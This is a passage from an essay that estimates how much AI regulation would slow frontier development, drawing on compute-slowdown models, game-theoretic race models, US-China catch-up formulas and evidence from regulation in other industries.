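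Most of the uncertainty in the simulated figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Another important input is how much software progress depends on experimental compute, which the developers took from a poll of AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less. With the median parameters, N stays between 5.2 and 6, and the median is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding. The real slowdown would probably be somewhat larger than the simulated one because the model treats training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes start again from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips.

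The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. The sixfold slowdown is relative to a company whose compute is also frozen. With one developer's preferred settings, the AI Futures Model predicts full automation of coding in 2030. Freezing compute growth at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, even without the cut. A company subject to both the freeze and the cut would be slowed by much more than a factor of six relative to a company whose compute keeps growing.

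The sixfold figure doesn't contradict the 17 months that the conversion formula gives for a 90% loss, because the formula assumes the remaining compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The 17-month estimate better suits a developer that loses 90% under the AI Futures Project's compute minimums, since these limit shares of compute and the remaining research compute would grow with the company. The sixfold figure would apply only if the rule also stopped the company from adding chips.

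### Accumulated compute and current software

Several earlier models give different answers because they calculate capability differently. The two main ones, Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE, multiply a stock of training compute by current software efficiency. This method works well enough when growth is smooth, but it handles a sudden cut less well, because a cut reduces the compute a company can use from then on but doesn't undo the training it has already done.

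Representing the cut as a tenfold reduction in the accumulated stock overstates the delay, because the company still has its best model and can go on training it. Under this approach, capability would drop tenfold overnight. If software had been improving tenfold a year and the loss of experiments cut that pace to a third, regaining the old level would take over three years.

A model that leaves the stock of past compute unchanged underestimates the delay, because each new algorithm then multiplies all the compute the company has ever used, including compute from training runs that finished before anyone had the idea. Losing training compute has little effect in such a model, so the slowdown is only r, the fall in research effort. In the example with r at 3.2 and b at 1, progress is 3.2 times slower instead of 5.6 times. In reality, a company needs compute to put a new algorithm into a model,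 and it has only a tenth as much as before.

### Three elasticities

A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut amounts to an elasticity of 0.78, because 10^0.78 is about 6. The ends of the interval correspond to 0.54 and 0.90. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses 0.5 in a model of pacing rules, so that four times the research compute makes research twice as fast. He chose that value for a scenario and did not estimate it. These figures measure different things, although they look like rival estimates of one number.

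| Source | What changes | In response to | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Time between two capability levels | A lasting cut in all research compute, with no growth before or after | 0.78 (0.54–0.90) |
| Gan | Speed of research at a given capability | The compute used for capability research at that moment | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth rate of the time horizon | Growth rate of research compute | 1 (about 0.9 with staff included) |

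The AI Futures figure includes two effects of losing compute: the company runs fewer experiments, and it has less training compute with which to use what it finds. Gan's equation has a single response to compute. If b is 1, an elasticity of 0.5 for research effort gives 0.75 for the whole slowdown, so a researcher could accept 0.5 for effort and still expect a total near 0.78.

Treating the elasticities as interchangeable can cause large errors. If a rule cut research compute tenfold and then froze it, progress would be 3.2 times slower at each capability level under Gan's equation and about six times slower under the AI Futures Model. Under the long-run relation of Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon would stop growing because compute had stopped growing. If research compute instead resumed fourfold annual growth after the cut, the delay under their model would be fixed at 20 months. Under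 Gan's equation, his 18-month takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, would be about 15 months longer. An analyst therefore has to know whether a rule lets compute grow before choosing an elasticity.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The fall in research effort, r, depends on how well researchers can make up for lost experiments. They might design experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first, or they might find that every promising idea still needs a trial that uses a lot of compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

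*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ for AI. Its data are 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the more substitutable compute and researchers should be. This reasoning gives a σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

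Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. This version measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can afford, and each one costs more as models grow. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

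The data don't show which of the two versions is right. The authors had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

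The table uses the slowdown formula to show how the effect of a tenfold cut in compute depends on σ, assuming that compute and labour start out equally important, b is 1 and the cut leaves labour unaffected.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research effort, today's labour | Slowdown, today's labour | Slowdown, unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 2.2 times | 4.7 times | 3.2 times |
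| 1 | 3.2 times | 5.6 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.83 (mild complements) | 3.6 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

With today's labour, the models give a slowdown of about five to six times for every elasticity of substitution between labour and compute except zero (perfect complements). The elasticity matters more when AI supplies as much research labour as a company could want. A limit on experiments then loses much of its effect if labour can replace compute, but constrains research more than before if it can't.

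The unlimited-labour column applies only if the rule does not restrict AI researchers. Because they also run on chips, a limit on all research compute would reduce their number as well as the compute for experiments. If AI researchers did all the research and both inputs fell tenfold, effort would fall about tenfold whatever the value of σ, or somewhat less if researchers working in parallel had been duplicating each other's work. If the limit covered only experiments, a developer could move chips to AI researchers instead, so a regulator who wants the limit to bind would be safer counting both uses.

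The near-zero estimate in the last row is also narrower than it looks, because that version of the model defines the number of experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. If a rule cuts both tenfold, the company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, but on smaller models. Those experiments would be less useful if their results didn't carry over to large models.

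Some evidence suggests that small experiments often can't replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues in which pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, a developer restricted to small models would lose part of the benefit of new algorithms as well as the compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, which gave no clear answer on whether many small experiments could replace large ones but found that some algorithms had worked only at large scale.

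Another possible cause of the historical pattern is that developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would pay off at large scale. A compute limit would give them reason to look for methods that suit small models. The AI Futures Model does not include such a shift towards research that needs less compute, although one of its developers expects the shift to speed up progress once AI labour is plentiful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and adds that automated researchers might find ways round the bottleneck.

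Recent theoretical work mostly assumes a value for σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research are complements, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case of mild complements (σ = 0.83 in the table). With compute fixed at today's level, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. By the same formula, a tenfold cut in compute would lower that ceiling to about three times today's pace. So even if labour and compute are complements, research under a severe compute limit could still match or exceed its present speed once AI labour is abundant.

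Developers are now in effect testing whether labour can replace compute. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. If labour can replace compute, algorithmic progress should have sped up by more than the growth in chips can explain. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because measuring algorithmic progress requires knowing how much compute each model took to train, and those figures have been unreliable since 2024. OpenAI's decision to move research compute to coding models suggests that it considers AI labour worth some lost experiments, though the share of compute it moved may have started very small.

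Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would measure σ directly but be very expensive. Replacing human labour with AI labour could make the trial cheaper. Another cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. To estimate the effect of a compute limit, it would be more useful to ask how much progress they would make with half the compute, or a tenth of it, since the effect of a large cut may not be the reverse of the effect of an increase.

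## How firms and rival countries respond

Models of research speed describe a single developer working with less compute. They estimate a rule's mechanical effect, which is the delay if the developer changes only what the rule forces it to change and everyone else changes nothing. The final effect can be quite different because the developer may move compute and staff to work the rule doesn't restrict, and rivals the rule doesn't cover may speed up, slow down or catch up. Economists study such responses with game theory, where each player chooses its best action given what the others do.

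### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

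If the industry's total resources stay fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

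The model also implies that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. A toy race, much simpler than the one in the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms have equal resources. A firm's chance of finishing first is its share of their combined speed, and the chance that its AI is safe is the share of its resources that it spends on safety. Each firm wants to finish first with a safe AI. If the other firms' speeds add up to S, its best speed is

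s = √(S² + S) − S

Each firm spends a third of its resources on speed when there are two firms, and 40% when there are three. If one of the two firms commits to 10%, the other can spend more on safety without losing much of its chance to win, so it cuts its own share for speed to 23%. The first firm's cut alone would reduce their combined speed by 35%, and the second firm's response brings the reduction to 50%.

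A firm would not choose such a large cut, because its chance of winning with a safe AI would fall from 33% to 27%. The best cut for it to commit to is 28%, which leaves both firms slightly better off but slows the race by only a tenth. A law could force a larger cut than any firm would choose, and the other firm's response would add to the delay.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, so capping every firm's compute always delays it. But when there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A cap could then delay AGI but increase the risk.

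### How far rivals slow down

The paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the direction of the response, but estimating the delay also requires knowing its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through an example in which three AI companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. The example covers the takeoff period in Gan's earlier model, from fully automated software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, each puts half its compute into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months. If they could agree on a common share, they would choose 0.06%, and the period would last 69 months.

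Suppose a rule holds only one company to 0.06%, and the other two slow from 50% to 35%. The other two would finish after about 20 months, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. The rule would therefore delay the frontier by two months, even though it delays one company by more than four years.

Whether rivals slow down depends on how much they stand to win. When one company slows slightly, the others are more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But with only one close competitor left, a head start can also be worth more. With three companies, one slowing slightly makes the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it. With four companies, the prize must be worth more than eight times what each would keep.

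The number of companies also matters a great deal. With two companies instead of three, the period lasts 28 months. A rule that drove one company out of the race could therefore add ten months without limiting anyone's compute, a delay that compliance accounting would miss. But this result depends on the assumptions. If every additional company adds its own risk of catastrophe, companies may choose to do less research as more join. Polborn, who co-wrote the AGI race paper, even found in an earlier model (2025) that extra players make everyone less reckless.

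All of these figures come from an illustration. Gan assumed a 50% research share rather than observing companies choose it, then set the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose that share. The example shows how large a response could be, but regulators can't use it to predict the actual size.

### When firms might slow down anyway

Two firms may hold back without any rule if they both fear a catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back is a stable outcome and racing is not. In between, both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

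The delay a law causes depends on how fast firms would have moved without it. In the high-risk case, a pacing law might cause little delay because firms would have slowed down anyway. In the middle case, a low-cost rule could cause a long delay if it changed firms' expectations.

A law that made firms reveal their internal capabilities could slow development far more than the work of writing the reports would. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities until deployment, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. New York's required summaries of internal risks go to the state, so they would help sustain a slower pace only if competitors could learn enough from them.

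In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms that see each other's decisions still race to disaster if neither is confident enough that the other is rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even a very large danger does not slow the race.

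### Moving effort around a rule

A rule that requires more safety work can speed up capability research. Suppose regulators in Gan's three-company example make every company raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The race becomes less dangerous, so the companies increase capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 16, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%.

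In this model, the companies take all of the extra compute from customers, whose payments don't count toward the companies' objectives. A real company needs that revenue, so the example probably exaggerates the response. The AI Futures Project's minimum share of compute for customers would rule out this response.

Firms can also pass safety work on to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it and brings it to market. The developer first invests in performance and safety, then the specialist adds to both, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them.

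Suppose, for illustration, that without regulation the developer brings the product to a safety level of 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 9. The developer knows the specialist must meet this requirement whatever level it starts from, so it can stop at 3 and save money. The finished product reaches 9, which is less safe than it was without the rule.

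Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the required level is no higher than what the market would have produced anyway, and that it doesn't happen if the rule covers the developer alone. Suitable requirements for both can leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will do less.

The model doesn't include calendar time, so its implications for pace have to be inferred. If safety work makes performance work more expensive, a developer that cuts safety work will find performance cheaper and may build a stronger model sooner. If the two costs are independent, the developer may keep the saving as profit. If safety work makes performance work cheaper, cutting it could slow the developer down. The model also has only one general-purpose developer, so it doesn't include a race. It does show that a law such as Colorado's AI Act, which adds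 almost nothing to a frontier developer's compliance budget, can still change what the developer does.

### China's lead time

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project judges that American developers are four to eight months ahead, but that if they stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. It would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and they would gradually run out of things to copy if American progress stopped.

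Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this argument into a formula. The follower makes some progress through its own research. It also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, so this second source shrinks as the gap does. Let u be the ratio of learned progress to own progress when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed,

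catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the two times are equal. The formula also gives the share of Chinese progress that would have to come from American work for catching up to take 12 months:

| American lead | Share of Chinese progress that comes from American work |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 58% |

The one-year catch-up time holds only if Chinese developers owe more than half of their progress to American work. With a 50% share and a six-month lead, they would catch up in a little over eight months. Gan takes his figures for the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so his results don't confirm either number.

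Benchmark scores can test the estimated American lead of four to eight months. The lead is how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. At the recent rate of increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead of that length should mean a gap of roughly five to nine points. But public scores leave out models that companies use only internally, so they could understate the lead if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

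Measuring the gap can't test the one-year figure, because the figure depends on what would happen if American progress stopped. It would help more to know how much Chinese developers gain from distillation and how fast they improve when they lose access to American models.

Followers' compute also matters. In Gan's full model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. Even a follower with less compute can catch a paused leader faster the longer the pause lasts. If both countries paused and China secretly resumed, catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause but 5.7 months if it resumed two years later, because it would have more chips by then.

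### From a domestic delay to a world delay

As long as American companies stay ahead, a rule that delays them also delays the world frontier. The table shows the effect of a rule that slows them by different amounts, assuming that they lead by six months and that 80% of Chinese developers' progress comes from American work. It also assumes that the speed of Chinese research stays constant and that neither country changes its policy in response.

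| American pace, compared with no rule | When China draws level | Later pace of the world frontier | Catch-up time that remains in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | never | 80% | 10 months |
| 50% | never | 50% | 7 months |
| 10% | after 16–17 months | 20% | none |
| 0% (halt) | after 12 months | 20% | none |

In the first two rows, China eventually slows to the American pace because it has less to copy, even though the rule doesn't apply in China. In the last two rows, China overtakes the United States, and the world frontier moves faster than American companies do. A permanent halt in the United States would stop the frontier for a year, after which it would advance at a fifth of its old pace, or faster if Chinese compute kept growing.

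China's response could make the world delay shorter or longer than this. If China put enough extra resources into AI to double the speed of its research, it would catch up with a halted America in about eight months instead of 12. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing by one country makes its opponent more likely to race, so American restraint might make China less likely to race. If China adopted similar rules, or if American companies felt less pressure from a slower China, the frontier would slow by more than the American rule alone would have slowed those companies.

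The effect of regulation on America's lead also depends on whether China can steal American models. The AI Futures Project argues that security at American companies is too weak to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. A rule that slowed these companies while they improved their security could therefore leave them with a larger lead once they have superhuman AI.

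### Relocation and incumbents

A company might also escape a rule by moving, depending on what triggers the rule. Moving could avoid a limit on the computing a company may do inside a country, but moving research elsewhere would not avoid a duty that applies to anyone who sells a model in a state.

If a limit removes 80% of a developer's research compute, and compute grows fivefold annually, the delay is one year. If the developer rebuilds half of the lost capacity abroad, its loss falls to 40% and the delay to just under four months. But a large data centre takes at least a year to build, so relocation could weaken a permanent limit while doing little to avoid a six-month pause. Renting existing capacity abroad would be faster if enough were available. The compute limits discussed so far are only proposals, so they provide no record of how many companies would leave.

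Rules could also favour the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Fixed costs give this warning some support, since the same compliance cost can delay a large developer by days and a small one by weeks. Thresholds can reverse this advantage, as in the RAISE Act, which places some duties only on larger developers.

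Companies can also support rules for reasons other than keeping out competitors. Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago News that a rule that binds every firm lets each of them spend more on safety without falling behind. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule protects incumbents.

A rule that protects incumbents doesn't necessarily slow the frontier. Delaying a small developer directly affects the frontier only if that developer would have overtaken the leaders or pushed them to go faster. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, keeping that developer out would slow the race, but in Polborn's earlier model, developers become more reckless when they have fewer competitors.

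## What regulation did to innovation in other industries

Models of how firms and rivals respond to regulation use mostly assumed numbers, because frontier developers have little experience of binding safety rules. Other industries have decades of records, which economists have used to estimate how regulating hiring, drugs, medical devices, personal data and stem-cell research affected innovation.

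Each estimate depends on a comparison group of firms, products or research fields that the rule didn't affect, which is used to approximate what would have happened without the rule. A poor comparison group can make a rule look several times more harmful than it was.

### A threshold at 50 employees

French companies take on extra duties once they have 50 employees. They must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to estimate how the duties affect innovation, measured by patents. The data cover about 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, each with 10 to 100 employees when it entered the sample.

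If the duties discourage growth, firms just below the threshold should be the most reluctant to innovate, because a successful invention could push them over it. The share of firms with a patent does drop just below 50 employees, after rising steadily with size, and then rises again more slowly. But firms near the threshold might differ for other reasons, so the paper also examines what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports grew. Among exporting manufacturers overall, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents roughly two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees showed no such increase.

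This comparison between firms near the threshold and firms further away is the strongest part of the study. Estimating the effect on the whole economy requires a model, in which the duties work like a tax on profit. Above the threshold, patents rise with firm size only 95% as steeply as below it, which corresponds to a tax of 2.6%. In the model, this tax reduces innovation by 5.7% and annual growth from 1.72% to 1.62%. At the lower rate, the economy takes about 6% longer to reach any given level of output, so the slowdown factor is 1.06.

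An earlier version of the paper by Aghion and colleagues put the loss at 5.4%, but the estimate is less certain than the closeness of the two figures suggests. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for statistical error in the two slopes, the middle half of their results ran from about 1% to 10.5%. Changing the assumed returns to research moved the loss between 2.9% and 9.2%. For exporting manufacturers alone, the loss was 14% to 15%.

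The missing patents were also mostly minor ones. The dip in patenting below 50 employees almost disappears when Aghion and colleagues count only the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. A firm that will have to pay for crossing the threshold has a reason to skip small improvements and try for a large advance. If a few large advances drive progress in a field, a 5.7% fall in patents overstates the harm to that progress.

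### Approval before sale

The best-known study of a safety rule's effect on innovation concerns medicines. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used earlier years to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the change. Companies introduced fewer than half that many, and he attributed the shortfall to the law.

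Peltzman compared the industry with its own past, which is a weak comparison. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, made companies and doctors more cautious in many countries. Critics also objected that counting new drugs gives a trivial variation on an old drug the same weight as a major treatment.

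*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where drug rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, then regulation roughly halved it. But Britain also tightened its rules during the decade, so the effect of the American law could be larger.

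Both drug studies measure output, but data on medical devices measure delay more directly, because the regulator records how long each review takes. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% longer in regulatory approval than the devices that followed it, a difference of 7.2 months. Those figures imply that reviews took roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones. Earlier research on drugs had found the reverse, an advantage to going first.

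Reviews were shorter when the regulator had published objective guidelines, while the novelty of the technology explained little of the extra wait. This suggests that much of the wait came from the regulator not yet knowing what evidence to ask for. The finding is relevant to frontier AI because each new model is in some sense the first of its kind and the tests are still changing.

Stern's comparison group went through the same approval system, so her estimate measures the penalty for going first but not the effect of requiring approval at all. It also leaves out devices that companies never developed because they expected a long review.

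The study also estimates that the delay accounted for 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. An analyst who put only that 7% into the conversion formula would predict a 15-day delay for a frontier developer whose compute grows fivefold a year. The actual delay for devices was 7.2 months, about 14 times as long.

The benefits of approval rules can also outweigh the delay and expense. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compare medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing. Testing delayed entry and made it more expensive, but buyers learned from it which products worked. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the one that maximised the total benefit to buyers and sellers, and Europe would have gained from more testing. A delay estimate on its own therefore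 can't show that a rule is too strict.

### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It covers any firm, anywhere, that processes the personal data of people in the EU. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

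The apps that left had only about 3.3% of the market between them, so the fall in new apps probably mattered more. Groups of apps launched after the GDPR attracted 45.3% less total use, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier groups, nearly the same as the fall in the number of apps launched. This suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the ones they never launched would have been about as popular as the ones they did. The number of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell somewhat less, by 40%, so developers could perhaps predict success a little.

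The study's main weakness, which it acknowledges, is that it has no untreated comparison group. It compared developers in the EU with developers in six countries outside it. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of the EU developers' apps disappeared, against 37.7% to 50% elsewhere. Either the law affected developers worldwide or something else caused the apps to disappear.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think most of the fall in the number of apps in Google's store in 2018 came from Google's own removal of outdated and low-quality apps, rather than from the GDPR. The apps Google was removing included some that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed between the first and second quarters of that year.

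Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and judged that the timing didn't fit. As further evidence that the GDPR was responsible, they cite the fact that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. But Google's removal of apps without privacy policies would produce the same pattern. Their survey of 650 German app developers is harder to attribute to Google. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

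The critique weakens the estimate for departures more than the one for new apps, because the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google did not control. But even there, the decline began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the GDPR, which is the paper's explanation, or the app market may have been maturing. The 47.2% is therefore better read as the size of the fall than as the effect of the law.

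### Limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with other money. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much this reduced American research. They traced all later papers that cited the field's core papers from before the decision. Their main comparison group was follow-up research on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. It was another breakthrough of the same period, and the policy didn't affect it.

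American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% short of its expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001 to 2003, and the United States recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities made up nearly all of their shortfall, apparently by finding other funders, and Americans with collaborators abroad were affected less than those without.

This is one of the few results that can be used to estimate the length of a delay. If American output had been 35% to 40% below its expected level throughout 2002 and 2003 and normal afterwards, the United States would have lost eight to ten months' worth of work. The worldwide delay to the field would have been shorter, because laboratories in other countries carried on.

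The estimate assumes that, without the policy, the American position in stem cells would have developed as it did in RNA interference. The two fields could have diverged for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as heavy investment by other governments in one of them. Citations also measure how much scientists publish, which may differ from how fast they approach a treatment.

### From the cost of research to its output

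A rule that makes research more expensive can be treated as a tax on research, and its effect depends on the elasticity of research to its cost. Most estimates of this elasticity come from changes in tax credits for research and development. In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002) used such changes in nine countries from 1979 to 1997. They found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run, which are elasticities of about 0.1 and 1.

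Later estimates are often higher. Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, found that a 10% fall in the cost of research led American firms to raise research spending relative to sales by about 20% even in the short run, an elasticity of 2. Studies of smaller firms have found even stronger responses, possibly because these firms are short of cash. Some of the measured increase may be other spending that firms relabeled as research to claim the tax credit. Firms would have no such reason to relabel spending under a safety rule, so these estimates could exaggerate the rule's effect on research.

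Suppose a safety rule adds 2% to the cost of all research. If t is the added cost as a fraction and ε is the elasticity, research falls to (1 + t)^(−ε) of its former level. When research compute grows at the continuous rate g, the conversion formula becomes

delay = ε × ln(1 + t) / g

Aghion and colleagues assume that 1% less research spending means about 0.67% less innovation, based on a British study of firms similar in size to those they studied. The table uses that value, and its last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

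| Elasticity of research to its cost | Fall in research | Fall in yearly innovation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Bloom and colleagues, short run) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 11 hours |
| 1 (Bloom and colleagues, long run) | 2.0% | 1.3% | 4.5 days |
| 2 (Rao) | 3.9% | 2.6% | 9 days |
| 3 (implied by the French model) | 5.8% | 3.9% | 13–14 days |

With an elasticity of 1, total spending stays the same and the rule's cost comes entirely out of research. This matches the fixed budget in the compliance calculations and gives the same 4.5 days as Scott Alexander's 2% burden. Frontier developers might respond less at first, because they order computing capacity a year or more ahead and hold a lot of cash. They might respond more over several years if the rule made investors less willing to fund new data centres.

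The last row comes from the French model's equation for how much research a firm chooses to do. A firm compares the profit from an invention with the cost of finding it, so a 2% rise in research costs has almost the same effect as a 2% tax on profit. Either one lowers innovation by about 4% at a firm well above the threshold. This equivalence holds only in models of this kind. In practice, a developer with no profits is affected immediately by a tax on research but not yet by a tax on profit.

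The delays in the table are one-off, but in the French model less research permanently slows growth. If innovation were 1.3% lower every year and progress slowed in proportion, a capability four years away would arrive 19 days late instead of 4.5.

### When rules stimulate innovation

Some economists argue that the right rules can make firms more inventive, whereas the estimates so far treat a rule as a burden. Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental regulation can lead firms to innovations whose benefits offset part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that rules stimulate the kind of innovation they call for, and the strong version is that regulated firms end up better off than they would have been without the rule.

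The weak version has good support. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among covered companies by as much as 10%, with no sign that they patented less in other fields. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found a more mixed result for American manufacturing. When an industry's compliance costs rose, its research spending later rose too, but there was little evidence that it produced more patents.

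The strong version is harder to believe as a general rule. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) objected in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that firms already have good reason to look for profitable improvements, and that the known savings were small compared with what companies spent on compliance. The hypothesis needs an explanation for why firms overlook good opportunities until a regulator forces them to look.

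Abiri (2025) applies the argument to AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He claims that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report faster development under well-designed governance, and that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The carmakers are a poor test of the hypothesis, because governments also subsidised electric cars and nobody knows how the two companies would have done under looser standards. Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can stimulate cleaner technology. The small effects are evidence against the claim that regulation severely damages an industry, but they don't show that regulation speeds up its development.

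His point about uncertainty has better evidence, including Stern's finding that published guidelines shortened reviews of medical devices. This evidence supports writing clear rules once a government has decided to regulate, but it doesn't show that development is faster with clear rules than with none.

For frontier AI, the weak version would mean that testing and security requirements lead to better tests and better security. This would be valuable, but it would bring new capabilities sooner only if the same work also made models more useful. Safety work can do this. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots much more helpful, though no law required that work.

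### Carrying the estimates over to AI

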